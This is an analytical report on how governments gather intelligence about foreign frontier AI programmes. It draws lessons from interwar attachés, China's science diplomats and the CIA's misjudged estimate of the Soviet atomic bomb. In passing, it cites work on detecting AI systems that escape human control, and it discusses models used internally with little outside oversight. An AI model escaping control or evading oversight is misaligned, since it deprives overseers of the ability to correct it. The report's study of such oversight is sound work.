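# Intelligence sources on foreign frontier AI programmes and their value for early warning

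## What there is to know about a foreign AI programme, and what counts as warning

Governments gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI programmes, meaning the companies, laboratories and state bodies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They want to know how far those programmes have come and to learn of a leap in capability before it takes effect. Most of the public record concerns the United States watching China, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 orders agencies to monitor foreign frontier projects. China also watches foreign laboratories, and has a much larger staff than the United States for reading what they publish.

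### How a frontier model is made, and what outsiders can see

A developer needs specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute, a great deal of data, and researchers who can use both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the steps that follow. Staff collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the chips process billions or trillions of examples and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples, human ratings, or problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. It takes less compute and more labour, and developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model does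 what they want. They may then use the model inside the company, release it to customers as a service, or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Outsiders see the two ends of this sequence best. Chips pass through supply chains, and a building that houses tens of thousands of them needs land, power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify agreements on AI, estimates that 20.2 million AI chips have been produced and finds that 15.7 million of them can be traced to the company that owns them. It judges that a site with the power of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would be difficult, though not impossible, to hide. At the other end, anyone with access to a released model can test it.

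The middle stages of a programme, training and post-training, are harder to observe. A photograph of a data centre does not show which model is being trained there or how well the run is going. Post-training is even harder to detect from outside because it needs less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger training runs. Progress therefore depends increasingly on work that leaves a smaller physical trace.

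Internal use is the least visible step. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes models that companies use for their own AI research, for writing training data and for maintaining their systems, with little outside oversight. It cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was in wide internal use late in its development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) adds Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which staff appear to have used before the public could. The delay between internal use and release may grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what laboratories would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected the laboratories to keep them internal, and only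 a fifth expected public release. One interviewee thought a company might train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, that is, trained on its outputs. A foreign observer who tested only the products would then underrate the company. Interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. All the named models are American, and the delay at a Chinese company could be longer or shorter.

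### Five questions about a programme

An observer may want to know five things about a foreign AI programme. The first is which models the developer has now, released or not, and what they can do. The second is what to expect from models still in training or only planned, which calls for judgment. The third is what chips, electricity, data, money and skilled people are available to the developer. The fourth is what the company's managers and the officials above them intend. The fifth is how the state or the armed forces will use the models. This use need not follow the frontier closely, since an older model may be good enough for a military task.

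An analyst who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and finds that it performs almost as well as the best American ones learns what exists now, or at least what the developer has chosen to release. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November 2026, covers questions that such a test leaves open. The committee found near-frontier performance in Chinese models, but it also found that much of the apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That second finding bears on future progress, which would depend on continued access to other developers' work. The committee also described open-weight release as a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent, a claim about intent that no performance test could confirm. For the military side, it used different material, in an annex on the developer Zhipu and the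 Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army.

People often treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American talk of China "catching up" mistakes ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, even though evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind. The reverse mistake is also possible. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete on something other than building the most capable model. If so, a lag at the frontier is weak evidence that Chinese leaders are failing to meet their own goals.

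### The sources, and the path to a decision

Governments learn about foreign programmes through several kinds of source:

- **Official observers** include attachés, whom a government posts to its embassies to report on a special field such as science or military affairs.
- **Human intelligence** is information obtained from people, whether secret agents, defectors, insiders or ordinary contacts.
- **Open-source intelligence** draws on publicly or commercially available material, such as papers, patents, tenders and news. It has nothing to do with open-source software.
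- **Physical and technical traces** include satellite images, power use, chip shipments and intercepted communications.
- **Tests of released models** measure directly what a product can do.

An all-source assessment combines whatever of these an agency has, secret and open.

Each type of source can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and social media posts as ways to find a hidden data centre, but expects such methods to have difficulty with a site that is under water or has strict security. For a secret model that only its makers use, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists human sources (spies, whistleblowers, careless insiders) and cyber espionage, and rates monitoring such a model as harder than monitoring one on public release. *Signals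 in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting AI systems that escape human control, similarly concludes that open sources cannot replace imagery, intercepted signals, or data on energy and finance.

Countries also give the sources different weight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts more than 60,000 people in China who collect and analyse open material on foreign science and technology, work the state has supported for about 65 years. CSET finds no American equivalent, and says US agencies have long treated open material as an aid to secret collection and given it low priority for funding.

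*AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, from the US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), divides intelligence work into a sequence of tasking, collection, processing, exploitation, analysis and dissemination. Someone decides what to look for, and collectors gather it. Specialists make the raw material usable, for instance by translating a document or measuring a building in an image. Analysts judge what it means, and their judgment goes to a reader who can act on it. If nobody assigns collectors to a company or city at the start, there will be a gap in coverage that even good analysis may never reveal.

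Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, identifies three points where warning can fail: analysts may misread the threat, the organisation may fail to get their judgment to the right person, or that person may be unwilling to accept it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were largely a failure of the third kind, if Davis (2003) is right. In *Strategic Warning*, written for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Davis argues from the public record that analysts had given a general warning of a major al-Qaeda attack, and that officials had received and believed it. The officials still did not take measures to match the warning, because doing so would have cost money, caused inconvenience and offended interest groups.

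### Warning, forecasting and description

Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, defines a warning as an explicit communication about a possible harmful change and its risks, meant to persuade a decision-maker or close adviser and prompt an informed decision. Proctor adopts an axiom from Cynthia Grabo, an early scholar of the subject, that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and recognised it as one, so an analyst who foresees a breakthrough but only files a memo has not given a warning.

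A forecast states how likely an event is, perhaps by a given date, and is judged by its accuracy. For Davis, warning instead aims to limit damage, and accuracy is only a means to that. He would therefore choose subjects by how much harm they could do before considering how probable they are. On this view, an agency might properly warn of a rival breakthrough it thought unlikely, provided that it said so and that inexpensive precautions existed.

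A laboratory that tests a foreign model in the week of its release is describing an event after it has happened. John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, said in an interview that Proctor quotes, "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." The test comes too late to warn that the model exists, but it may be in time to warn that criminals or an army will soon be using it. Whether a finding counts as early warning therefore depends on which event it concerns and whose decision it could inform.

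Proctor therefore objects to definitions that set a fixed period, such as "six months to two years". Whether a warning is timely depends on how fast the threat develops and when decisions must be made. An expected military attack may leave months for a response, while responding to a new technology may require research and budgets that governments decide on years in advance.

Warning fails in two ways. In a miss, the event happens without a usable warning, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than US analysts had expected. In a false alarm, an agency warns of an event that does not happen or a danger that never existed. The standard example is the 2002 US intelligence estimate that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. An agency that warns on thinner evidence will miss fewer events but raise more false alarms, and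 only better evidence or better analysis reduces both.

False alarms do lasting damage because officials remember them. Davis lists this memory, along with the burden of precautions that may prove unnecessary, among the reasons officials delay acting on sound warnings. Ikani gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. US agencies warned of it in accurate detail and convinced their own government, but the French and German governments doubted them, partly because of the false alarm over Iraq two decades earlier.

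Warnings are harder to grade than the two labels suggest. A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards, because it gave its reader time to avert the threat. If the United States tightened chip export controls after a warning and the feared Chinese model never appeared, outsiders could not easily tell whether the controls had stopped it or nobody had been about to build it. Ikani therefore grades warnings on a five-step scale, from full success to complete failure, with separate grades for analysis, delivery and reception.

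### Strategic technological surprise

Governments most want warning of strategic technological surprise. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, Hoover Institution, May 2026) defines this as a development in technology that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. A development must meet every part of the definition, so a clever new model that changes nobody's plans does not qualify, and neither does a large change that everyone had prepared for.

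They sort such surprises by the point in a technology's life at which they strike:

| Stage | What catches people unprepared | Example from Langan Riekhof and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A discovery that overturns accepted science | Penicillin, 1928 |
| Timing | An expected advance that comes at an unexpected date | The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 |
| Application | A new use for a familiar technology | Hobby drones as weapons in Ukraine |
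| Diffusion | The speed or scale of adoption | Facebook as a main source of news |
| Later effects | Consequences years on, or in combination with other changes | The printing press; the internet |

A case can move from one row to another as it unfolds. Most worry about foreign AI programmes is about when rivals will build stronger models, since nobody doubts that they will. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months rather than years away. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap sooner than intelligence agencies expected. Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that the greater future risk lies further down the table, in unplanned uses and slow systemic effects.

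Their definition also requires that the person surprised be a decision-maker responsible for policy on the matter. By this definition, the R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 was a strategic surprise, although it did not shock most AI researchers. Decision-makers can therefore be surprised by facts that specialists already know and have even published. A warning that reaches the right official can also fail because it comes too early, seems improbable or does not suit the official's agenda.

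The definition is awkward for measuring how well agencies perform, because a surprise is strategic only if it calls for a major response, and Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that this leaves the label partly to policymakers' discretion. The same foreign model could count as a strategic surprise under a government that reacted strongly and as ordinary news under a calmer one. An older, narrower usage avoids some of this problem by covering only the battlefield. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), written about US Army research, treats surprise as a loss of military advantage to, for example, a new autonomous weapon. Such a loss is easier to identify, but this usage would exclude a commercial chatbot, however much it affected national plans.

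### How AI differs from a weapons programme

Much of the doctrine on warning developed around Soviet missiles and bombs, which a state ordered, paid for and kept secret, whereas private firms build most frontier AI. The Hoover Institution, summarising the paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin, says adversary states produced the classic surprises, while many of today's come from civilian laboratories and companies and are often on the public record from the start. Intelligence agencies have not been organised to watch for surprises of this kind. According to CSET, American collection on science and technology has favoured military affairs over emerging technologies in general.

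AI developers also publish a great deal, so the open record covers methods and finished products well, but it contains little about what companies are holding back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some developers are highly transparent, but that public knowledge of how most advanced models are built and used is limited, especially for models in internal use. For AI, Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore seem too hopeful when they say that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the difficulty is picking out what matters.

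The purpose of a dual-use technology, one with both civil and military uses, is harder to infer. An observer can tell roughly what the owner of a missile factory intends. A model that writes good software can also help write malicious software, even though its developer may have built it only for customers. The capability is easy to establish in such a case, but showing that military use is intended requires other evidence.

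Rapid progress can also make an assessment out of date before it arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if an assessment took a year to collect, write and clear, AI agents would by then be able to complete tasks more than three times as complex as those it described. Some of the responses it might prompt, such as new research programmes or changes to a defence budget, still take years.

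## Attachés and science diplomats

The best record of official observers watching foreign technology dates from the period between the world wars, when the US Army and Navy posted attachés to Berlin, Tokyo and other capitals. Their reports survive, so historians can compare them with what the foreign forces actually had. The leading study, Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), covers this US attaché system, which was apparently the most extensive of any great power.

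Mahnken wanted to explain why intelligence organisations often fail to notice that another country, friendly or hostile, has developed a new weapon or way of fighting. According to *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003), he used archival records to examine how well the American services had understood nine cases from Japan, Germany and Britain between 1918 and 1941. During that period, navies were learning to fight with aircraft carriers, armies were combining tanks with other arms, and planners were working out how to land troops from the sea. Because the cases were chosen from innovations that did happen, the study can show what observers missed but not how often they raised false alarms.

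### What the attachés caught and missed

Mahnken found a mixed record. American observers sometimes missed a new technology or doctrine completely, and sometimes reported accurate facts whose importance nobody recognised. They did well on armour, and what they learned from German and British units helped shape the organisation and doctrine of American tank forces. Their observations of Japanese landings in China also influenced the design of American landing craft. They did much worse on German air doctrine and on Germany's ballistic and cruise missiles. They also failed to understand many of the weapons and methods that Japan had developed to get around the technical superiority of its Western rivals.

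This assessment is more favourable than most. Belt (2020), in *Dorwart's History of the Office of Naval Intelligence, 1865–1945*, describes the literature on American naval intelligence as largely critical, and Forest says Mahnken's book challenges earlier studies that described both services as ineffective.

Koch, in *The Role of US Army Military Attaches Between the World Wars*, is closer to the critics. He found no evidence that attachés' reports influenced either American weapons or strategic planning before the war. The Army's Military Intelligence Division in Washington received thousands of reports, and most lay forgotten in its files. Koch and Mahnken contradict each other on tanks, and Mahnken's documented example of influence should count for more than Koch's failure to find any. Koch may well be right about strategic planning, since most reports covered details like the number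 of men in a motorised regiment or the specifications of a new gun, and the war planners had little use for them.

Koch also found that the attachés were much better at facts than at judgments. Their reports on equipment and organisation were surprisingly accurate, while those on politics could be badly wrong. In 1934 the American attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was about to restore its monarchy under the old general Erich Ludendorff. The Army's intelligence staff wanted figures it could add up, and did not expect attachés to analyse or explain what they collected.

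An attaché's superiors could ignore him even when his observations were sound. In October 1934 Colonel Jacob Wuest, the attaché in Berlin, saw a great deal of military activity on a drive around Germany and predicted imminent war. The ambassador, William Dodd, already thought him excitable about German rearmament. Dodd wrote in his diary that Wuest "was not specific and I had little time to listen." Wuest was right that Germany was arming, but war was about five years away, so his warning was partly a false alarm. Had he been more careful, he might have separated what he had seen from his prediction of when war would start.

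### Access in Berlin and Tokyo

Preparation contributed little to the attachés' success in Germany. Truman Smith, one of the most effective of them, spent two weeks at the Military Intelligence Division before he left for Berlin in 1935, and remembered little beyond superficial instruction in codes and finance. Many officers thought the job was a dead end, and in 1923 the Army's head of intelligence told a class of officers that it was "open to question" whether an attaché should even speak the local language, because fluency might make him lose his objectivity.

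Attachés in Berlin benefited from hosts who were willing to talk. Forest attributes the American successes there to talented attachés and their close relations with German officers, through which they obtained some of Germany's most closely held military secrets. Kenneth Strong, a British attaché whose recollections Koch cites, said German officers routinely volunteered sensitive information about rearmament because they thought another war with Britain would ruin their country.

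Japan had once been even more open. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a thesis based on the attachés' original reports, describes an American naval attaché of the 1920s who wrote to the Japanese Navy Ministry to ask how many aircraft and air stations it had. The ministry answered in full. When one reply seemed vague, he asked for a meeting, and a slightly embarrassed officer explained that the naval air service could not give a figure for its reserve personnel because it had none. American visitors toured aircraft factories at leisure and questioned the designers and workmen. Pyke rates American assessments of Japanese air power in that decade as highly accurate, from pilot skill to raw material supplies.

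The attachés' visits to the naval yard at Sasebo show how this access ended. In 1931 the Japanese officer in charge volunteered to his American visitors that the navy was having trouble keeping its ships' hulls clean. The next inspection was almost five years later, after Japan had announced that it would leave the treaties limiting the size of navies. The attaché had to protest to the yard's commander to get into some of the workshops, and he reported learning nothing of value.

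After war between Japan and China began in July 1937, Japan closed its air bases and aircraft factories to foreigners. The attachés had to rely on newspapers, official statements, aviation magazines and chance sightings. One report from July 1938 was a short paragraph translated from a Russian periodical of the previous year. It said that the Japanese practised dive bombing, which Washington had known for years.

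The Army made its own work harder by never sending an air specialist to Tokyo. It left an infantry or artillery officer to observe both Japanese air services, although the Navy eventually posted an assistant attaché for air.

Moscow was difficult in a different way. Before Major Ivan Yeaton went there as attaché in 1939, he read the Army's files on the Soviet Union and found that they relied overwhelmingly on official Soviet sources. Koch writes that this left him with the impression that an attaché in Moscow could obtain only what the authorities wanted him to have. An attaché in that position may send home a steady flow of reports whose volume can hide how little independent information they contain.

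### Mahnken's three patterns

From his nine cases Mahnken draws three patterns, which Forest sets out as follows:

- Intelligence agencies are more inclined to follow established weapons than to search for new kinds.
- They are more inclined to notice small improvements to weapons that have proved their value in war than to study technology and doctrine that nobody has tried in combat.
- They recognise an innovation more easily in a field that their own armed services are exploring than in one that those services have ignored or rejected.

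Mahnken blames an organisational culture that relies too heavily on past experience. Officers at home decide what to ask attachés, and they ask about what they know. German missiles were a new kind of weapon that nobody had yet used in battle, so few people would have thought to ask about them. Armies had used tanks in the First World War, and American officers building up their own tank forces could see at once why a German experiment mattered.

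Pyke's evidence on the Japanese navy partly supports the last pattern. The Americans judged Japanese battleships fairly well, apart from the huge Yamato class, because the two navies used battleships in similar ways. They badly misjudged Japanese night fighting and torpedoes, where Japanese practice differed from their own.

Japanese naval aviation is harder to fit into the three patterns. All three predict that American observers would follow it well, because the US Navy was developing aircraft carriers itself, fighters and bombers were established weapons, and Japan was using them openly in China. Yet the US Navy knew almost nothing about how Japan used its carriers and assumed that the Japanese were far behind. Nine cases can suggest where observers are likely to have blind spots, but they are too few to show that observers will reliably notice developments elsewhere.

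### How accurate reports were explained away

American observers in the 1920s correctly reported that Japan bought or copied foreign aircraft. By 1937 Japanese companies were designing their own, but the old view persisted in most reports. Pyke found that good evidence against it reached Washington several times.

In February 1938 a Japanese A5M fighter was shot down over the Chinese city of Nanchang, and Chinese engineers tested it. American officers were surprised to find that the airframe, engine and instruments had all been made in Japan, some of them to Japanese designs. They concluded in their report that Japan no longer depended on foreign supplies to build aircraft. Pyke knows of no other report that drew this general lesson from a particular machine.

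The B5N, a carrier-based attack aircraft, had been in service for a year before the assistant naval attaché for air happened to photograph three of them over Yokohama in July 1939. He estimated the aircraft's performance remarkably well from that sighting and later inspected one from 50 feet away. In 1940 another attaché sent home accurate data from a B5N that the Chinese had captured intact and tested. The B5N was then the best aircraft of its type in the world and entirely Japanese, but none of the officers who wrote or read these reports remarked on that.

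The naval attaché and his assistants spent an hour inspecting a G3M bomber. They called it a credit to Japanese manufacturing and took it for a copy of a German Heinkel. Other American observers had already identified it as a copy of a German Junkers. They disagreed about the original because the G3M was not a copy. The attaché believed so strongly in Japanese copying that he found a foreign source even for an aircraft that did not exist. In November 1940 a source rated as reliable described the new Zero fighter as having two engines, one pulling and one pushing, and the attaché traced this imaginary aircraft to a design by the Dutch firm Fokker.

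Better information on the Zero arrived in January 1941, when the Japanese let the assistant naval attaché sit in the cockpit at an exhibition. He reported its weight, its engine power and the alloy used in its wings. Some readers in the United States accused him of understating its weight and overstating its speed. American engineers could not see why anyone would build so light a fighter. This was a clear case of mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and works as you do. The light design made sense for Japan, whose industry had difficulty making powerful engines. The designer saved weight by leaving out armour for the pilot and self-sealing fuel tanks, which gave the aircraft exceptional range and agility.

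Before about 1990 most historians, including John Dower, blamed these errors on racism. Pyke accepts that prejudice played a part but argues that it cannot explain why reports from 1922 were much better than those from 1938. In his view the root cause was Japanese secrecy, which made facts scarce and led observers to fill the gaps with old opinions, national stereotypes and mirror imaging. Mahnken also gives weight to secrecy, and to the speed of technical change, but puts more emphasis on the observers themselves, especially their mirror imaging and the habits of their own services.

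Pyke's argument from timing is strong against racism as the main cause but weaker as a case for secrecy. Japan copied in 1922 and no longer did in 1938, so observers who never revised the belief that it copied would have become less accurate even if the country had been open. Pyke's own examples also show that secrecy was not the whole problem. Attachés photographed the B5N, walked around the G3M and sat in the Zero, but what they learned did not change the general assessment. Secrecy probably did its harm by keeping such reports rare, because a dozen accurate reports in one year would have been harder to dismiss than one or two among hundreds that repeated the accepted view.

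The same attachés were consistently right about Japanese industry. They reported the shortages of raw materials, machine tools and skilled labour that crippled the Japanese air services during the war. They followed naval construction through the government's budgets to parliament, and in 1937 an American summary based only on those budgets listed almost every Japanese warship correctly. Inputs of this kind are difficult to hide and slow to change. Attachés could use them to judge how long Japan could fight, but not how good its aircraft were.

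Pyke thinks the industrial assessments mattered more, since the United States planned for a long war of attrition and won one. He also doubts that better reports on aircraft would have prevented the defeats of December 1941. The Americans and British did not find out where and when Japan would attack, and an accurate technology assessment would not have supplied that warning. Pyke cites an estimate that even 40 minutes' notice at Pearl Harbor would have come close to crippling the raid.

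### From pork inspection to science diplomacy

Armed services send attachés to watch foreign armed services, and science attachés are the civilian equivalent for research. Lisle's *The Origins, Work, and Legacy of the World War I Science Attachés* traces their history back to a dispute over American pork. In 1898 German newspapers claimed that the meat was giving people trichinosis, a parasitic disease. Charles Stiles, an American zoologist stationed in Berlin, examined the suspect shipment and showed that the story was false. He went home the following year, and the United States did not replace him.

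During the First World War the National Research Council, a body set up to organise American science, sent three science attachés to London, Paris and Rome. They produced 1,650 reports on subjects from submarine detection to pigeon training. Part of their job was to prevent duplication. Henry Bumstead, the physicist sent to London, found that as many as six American emissaries had investigated the same subject within two or three months without knowing of one another. He and his colleagues kept track of who was working on what, answered specific questions from home and arranged introductions.

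The three men succeeded largely because their hosts were allies who wanted to share. Bumstead found no technical secret that the British were unwilling to share with the United States. American military attachés, whose duties included espionage, had a harder time. The French refused to let the attaché in Paris visit the front or even the rear areas. Bumstead warned that wartime conditions had been so abnormal that little of the experience would apply in peacetime. The posts ended when the money ran out after the war.

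The idea returned in 1945 in an appendix to *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the engineer Vannevar Bush's report arguing for government funding of research. The State Department sent a biochemist, Earl Evans, to London as science attaché in late 1947. His office was meant to help scientists move between the two countries and to keep in close contact with British laboratories and agencies. In 1950 a State Department study led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended placing scientists in major embassies generally. The department did so, let the programme lapse by the mid-1950s, and revived it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

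Most American diplomats who now do this work are generalists who usually cover environment, science, technology and health together. In 2022 the State Department added a bureau for cyberspace and digital policy, which has trained diplomats to cover digital subjects. Britain's foreign and science ministries jointly run a more specialised service, the Science and Innovation Network. Its officers work from embassies and consulates, mainly to build research partnerships. Both countries therefore have people abroad who meet AI researchers through their work, though for most of them early warning is at best a side effect.

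### China's science and technology diplomats

China runs a network with a more commercial purpose. Its Ministry of Science and Technology employs more than 140 science and technology diplomats at embassies and consulates in 52 countries. The best public account of them is *China's Foreign Technology Wish List*, a CSET study by Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021).

The ministry asks companies and research institutes in China to describe on forms the technology they lack, and passes the answers to its diplomats. The diplomats look for foreign companies, universities or individual researchers who could supply it, with help from Chinese professional associations abroad and from groups linked to the Communist Party. They then write up each prospect, often with advice on whether to invest, buy a licence or set up a joint venture. Some also help arrange events at which Chinese investors meet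 foreign businesses.

The ministry publishes these write-ups in a monthly bulletin. Fedasiuk and colleagues collected every one from 2015 to 2020, a total of 642 projects from 335 organisations and individuals in 37 countries. Russia supplied the most projects (112), followed by the United States (77), Britain (62) and Japan (57). The researchers sorted the projects by hand into the ten priority industries in the government's *Made in China 2025* plan. They also searched the descriptions for words related to AI and found them in 171 projects, or 27 percent.

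To find out whether the reports led to anything, they randomly picked 30 of the targeted companies from 2015 and 2016 and looked for later dealings with China. They found that 14 had formed a partnership with a Chinese firm or otherwise exposed their intellectual property, eight had not, and the other eight were unclear. CSET concludes in its summary that Chinese diplomats "seem to be successful in acquiring foreign technology."

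The 14 cases are weaker evidence than that suggests. Some are clear, such as an American water-treatment company that signed an agreement with a utility group in Nanjing a year after the Houston consulate recommended it. But the count also includes a Korean company that attended a conference in Chengdu, and a British one whose former software developer took a job in e-commerce in Shenzhen. In a few cases the link to China came before the report, as when a Chinese company bought the Norwegian firm Goodtech five days before the embassy in Oslo filed its report. There was also no comparison group of companies that no diplomat had recommended. Many technology companies look for business in China, so without such a group it is impossible to tell how much difference a recommendation made. Fedasiuk and colleagues themselves describe the list as a signal of intent rather than capability.

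The study also shows how much a network can depend on one post. The consulate in Houston accounted for 89 percent of the projects from the United States. The US government ordered it closed in July 2020, and the bulletin listed only one more American project before the study ended. However, the Chinese government may have kept later reports out of the bulletin, and the most sensitive ones may never have appeared there.

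The bulletin has limited value as evidence about how China watches frontier AI. Its AI projects were things like video recognition, software that lets drones identify objects, and tools for designing chips. Diplomats preferred young companies that needed money and might welcome a Chinese partner, and the leading American AI laboratories today do not fit that description well. A search that starts from what Chinese firms say they lack is also more likely to find technology that meets known needs than unexpected ideas. The Americans in Mahnken's cases had a similar habit of noticing what their own side was already working on.

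The bulletin may be more useful to foreign readers. When diplomats in several countries look for the same kind of chip-making equipment or sensor, they reveal what Chinese industry cannot yet make. An American analyst could learn this from the ministry's website without sending anyone to China.

### What an attaché could learn about an AI programme

An American technology officer in Beijing can attend conferences, ask to visit companies, talk to officials and professors, and travel to provinces where local governments decide which data centres and start-ups to support. The officer can learn which policies officials enforce in practice, whether engineers complain of chip shortages, and how confident managers are about their next product. This information mainly concerns resources and intentions. Surveillance of foreigners in Beijing makes frank conversation less likely than it was in Berlin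 in 1935.

The officer is unlikely to learn what an unreleased model can do or what a company plans to train next. A trained airman could estimate the B5N's performance by watching it fly, but a visitor to an AI company has nothing comparable to watch. Employees who know these things have commercial and legal reasons not to tell a foreign official.

Koch's findings are another reason for modest expectations. Attachés reported reliably on things they could count but judged politics poorly. The attaché in Berlin, for example, predicted a monarchy. Much of what can be counted about AI, including chips, data centres and test scores, is now available from other sources. That leaves the embassy to report largely on ambition, confidence and the mood among officials, which are the kind of subject attachés judged poorly.

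Mahnken's patterns partly apply to AI. An observer who thinks of AI as large language models trained on ever more chips will ask about the next such model, and may overlook a Chinese group with a different approach. AI has no real counterpart to proof in war, but a successful release has some of the same effect. A new training method may attract little attention in a published paper until a product that uses it does well.

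The pattern about a country's own services needs more adjustment for AI. Navy airmen in the 1930s compared foreign aircraft with ones the Navy flew. Private companies train the American frontier models, and their staff know which methods they have tried and abandoned. Diplomats and intelligence officers usually do not know this, so they may fail to recognise an important idea even when American developers are working on it. The government would therefore need outside specialists to read their reports.

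Americans who said in the 1920s that Japan copied its aircraft were right, but their successors misjudged the Zero because they assumed the same of each new aircraft instead of checking. A reader in Washington who believes that Chinese companies only copy will tend to make a similar mistake, attributing any strong model to distillation from American ones. He may often be right, given what the House Homeland Security Committee found, but Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips also have good reason to make design choices that look odd to American engineers who have plenty.

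In other respects military aviation is a poor analogy for AI. Washington needed attachés to get the specifications of a Japanese fighter, whereas anyone can test a released AI model from home. AI companies also have commercial reasons to advertise, which the Japanese navy did not. AI also develops much faster. The Americans noticed the B5N a year late, but it remained the best aircraft of its kind until the middle of 1942, so the information was still useful. If a report on an AI model arrived a year late, the developer would probably have replaced the model already.

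An officer in the country can notice when access changes. The refusals at Sasebo in 1936 were a sign that the Japanese navy had more to hide, and they came more than five years before Pearl Harbor. If a Chinese AI company that used to welcome visitors and send its researchers to conferences stopped doing both, that might be an indicator, an event more likely if an important development is under way than if it is not. It would be a weak indicator, because Japan closed so many sites at about the same time that the closures did not show which yard or factory mattered most, and because an AI company may turn visitors away to protect trade secrets or because officials have told it to.

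## How past technology assessments turned out

A technology assessment is a judgment of what another country can build now or will be able to build by a given date. Analysts at home make it by combining facts from attachés and other observers. Historians can check an old assessment if it was specific and the archives have opened. The best-known cases are large errors in both directions. American analysts expected the Soviet atomic bomb years later than it arrived, and later believed the Soviet Union had missiles and computer networks that it did not have. Analysts look much better when researchers score a large set of forecasts together, but few of those forecasts tried to predict when a rival would make a breakthrough.

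### The Soviet atomic bomb

On 6 July 1948, President Truman received the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which put the earliest remotely possible date for a first Soviet atomic bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one. Later accounts give other figures for the gap, such as "nearly three years" in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, which fits neither date.

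The CIA had made several attempts at the question by then. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them in order:

| Date of estimate | When the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb | How early the test came |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | At least 4 months before the range began |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | At least 16 months before the "almost certain" limit |
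| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months before the earliest date, 46 before the most probable |
| 24 August 1949 | The same | The same |

As Steury remarks, further analysis made the forecasts more precise and less accurate.

Western analysts had hoped to follow the Soviet nuclear programme through published papers. Soviet security prevented this, and by March 1948 the CIA's field reports claimed that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. The analysts turned to uranium, which they thought they could measure. The United States controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which contained 50 percent uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. Western governments had also restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The analysts concluded that shortages would hold the Soviets back, but their figures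 for Soviet reserves came from prewar geological surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of these deposits.

They did have indirect evidence of a larger programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making distilled calcium metal for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January it was sending 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

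In a June 1947 report, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they reasoned that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to supply them and kept the old reserve figures. The next month, a source at Bitterfeld produced shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a uranium plant near Moscow. Even so, the December 1947 forecast put the first Soviet bomb later than the previous forecast had. By July 1948 the CIA accepted that it had underestimated Soviet uranium and raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1955, but it did not bring forward its date for the first one.

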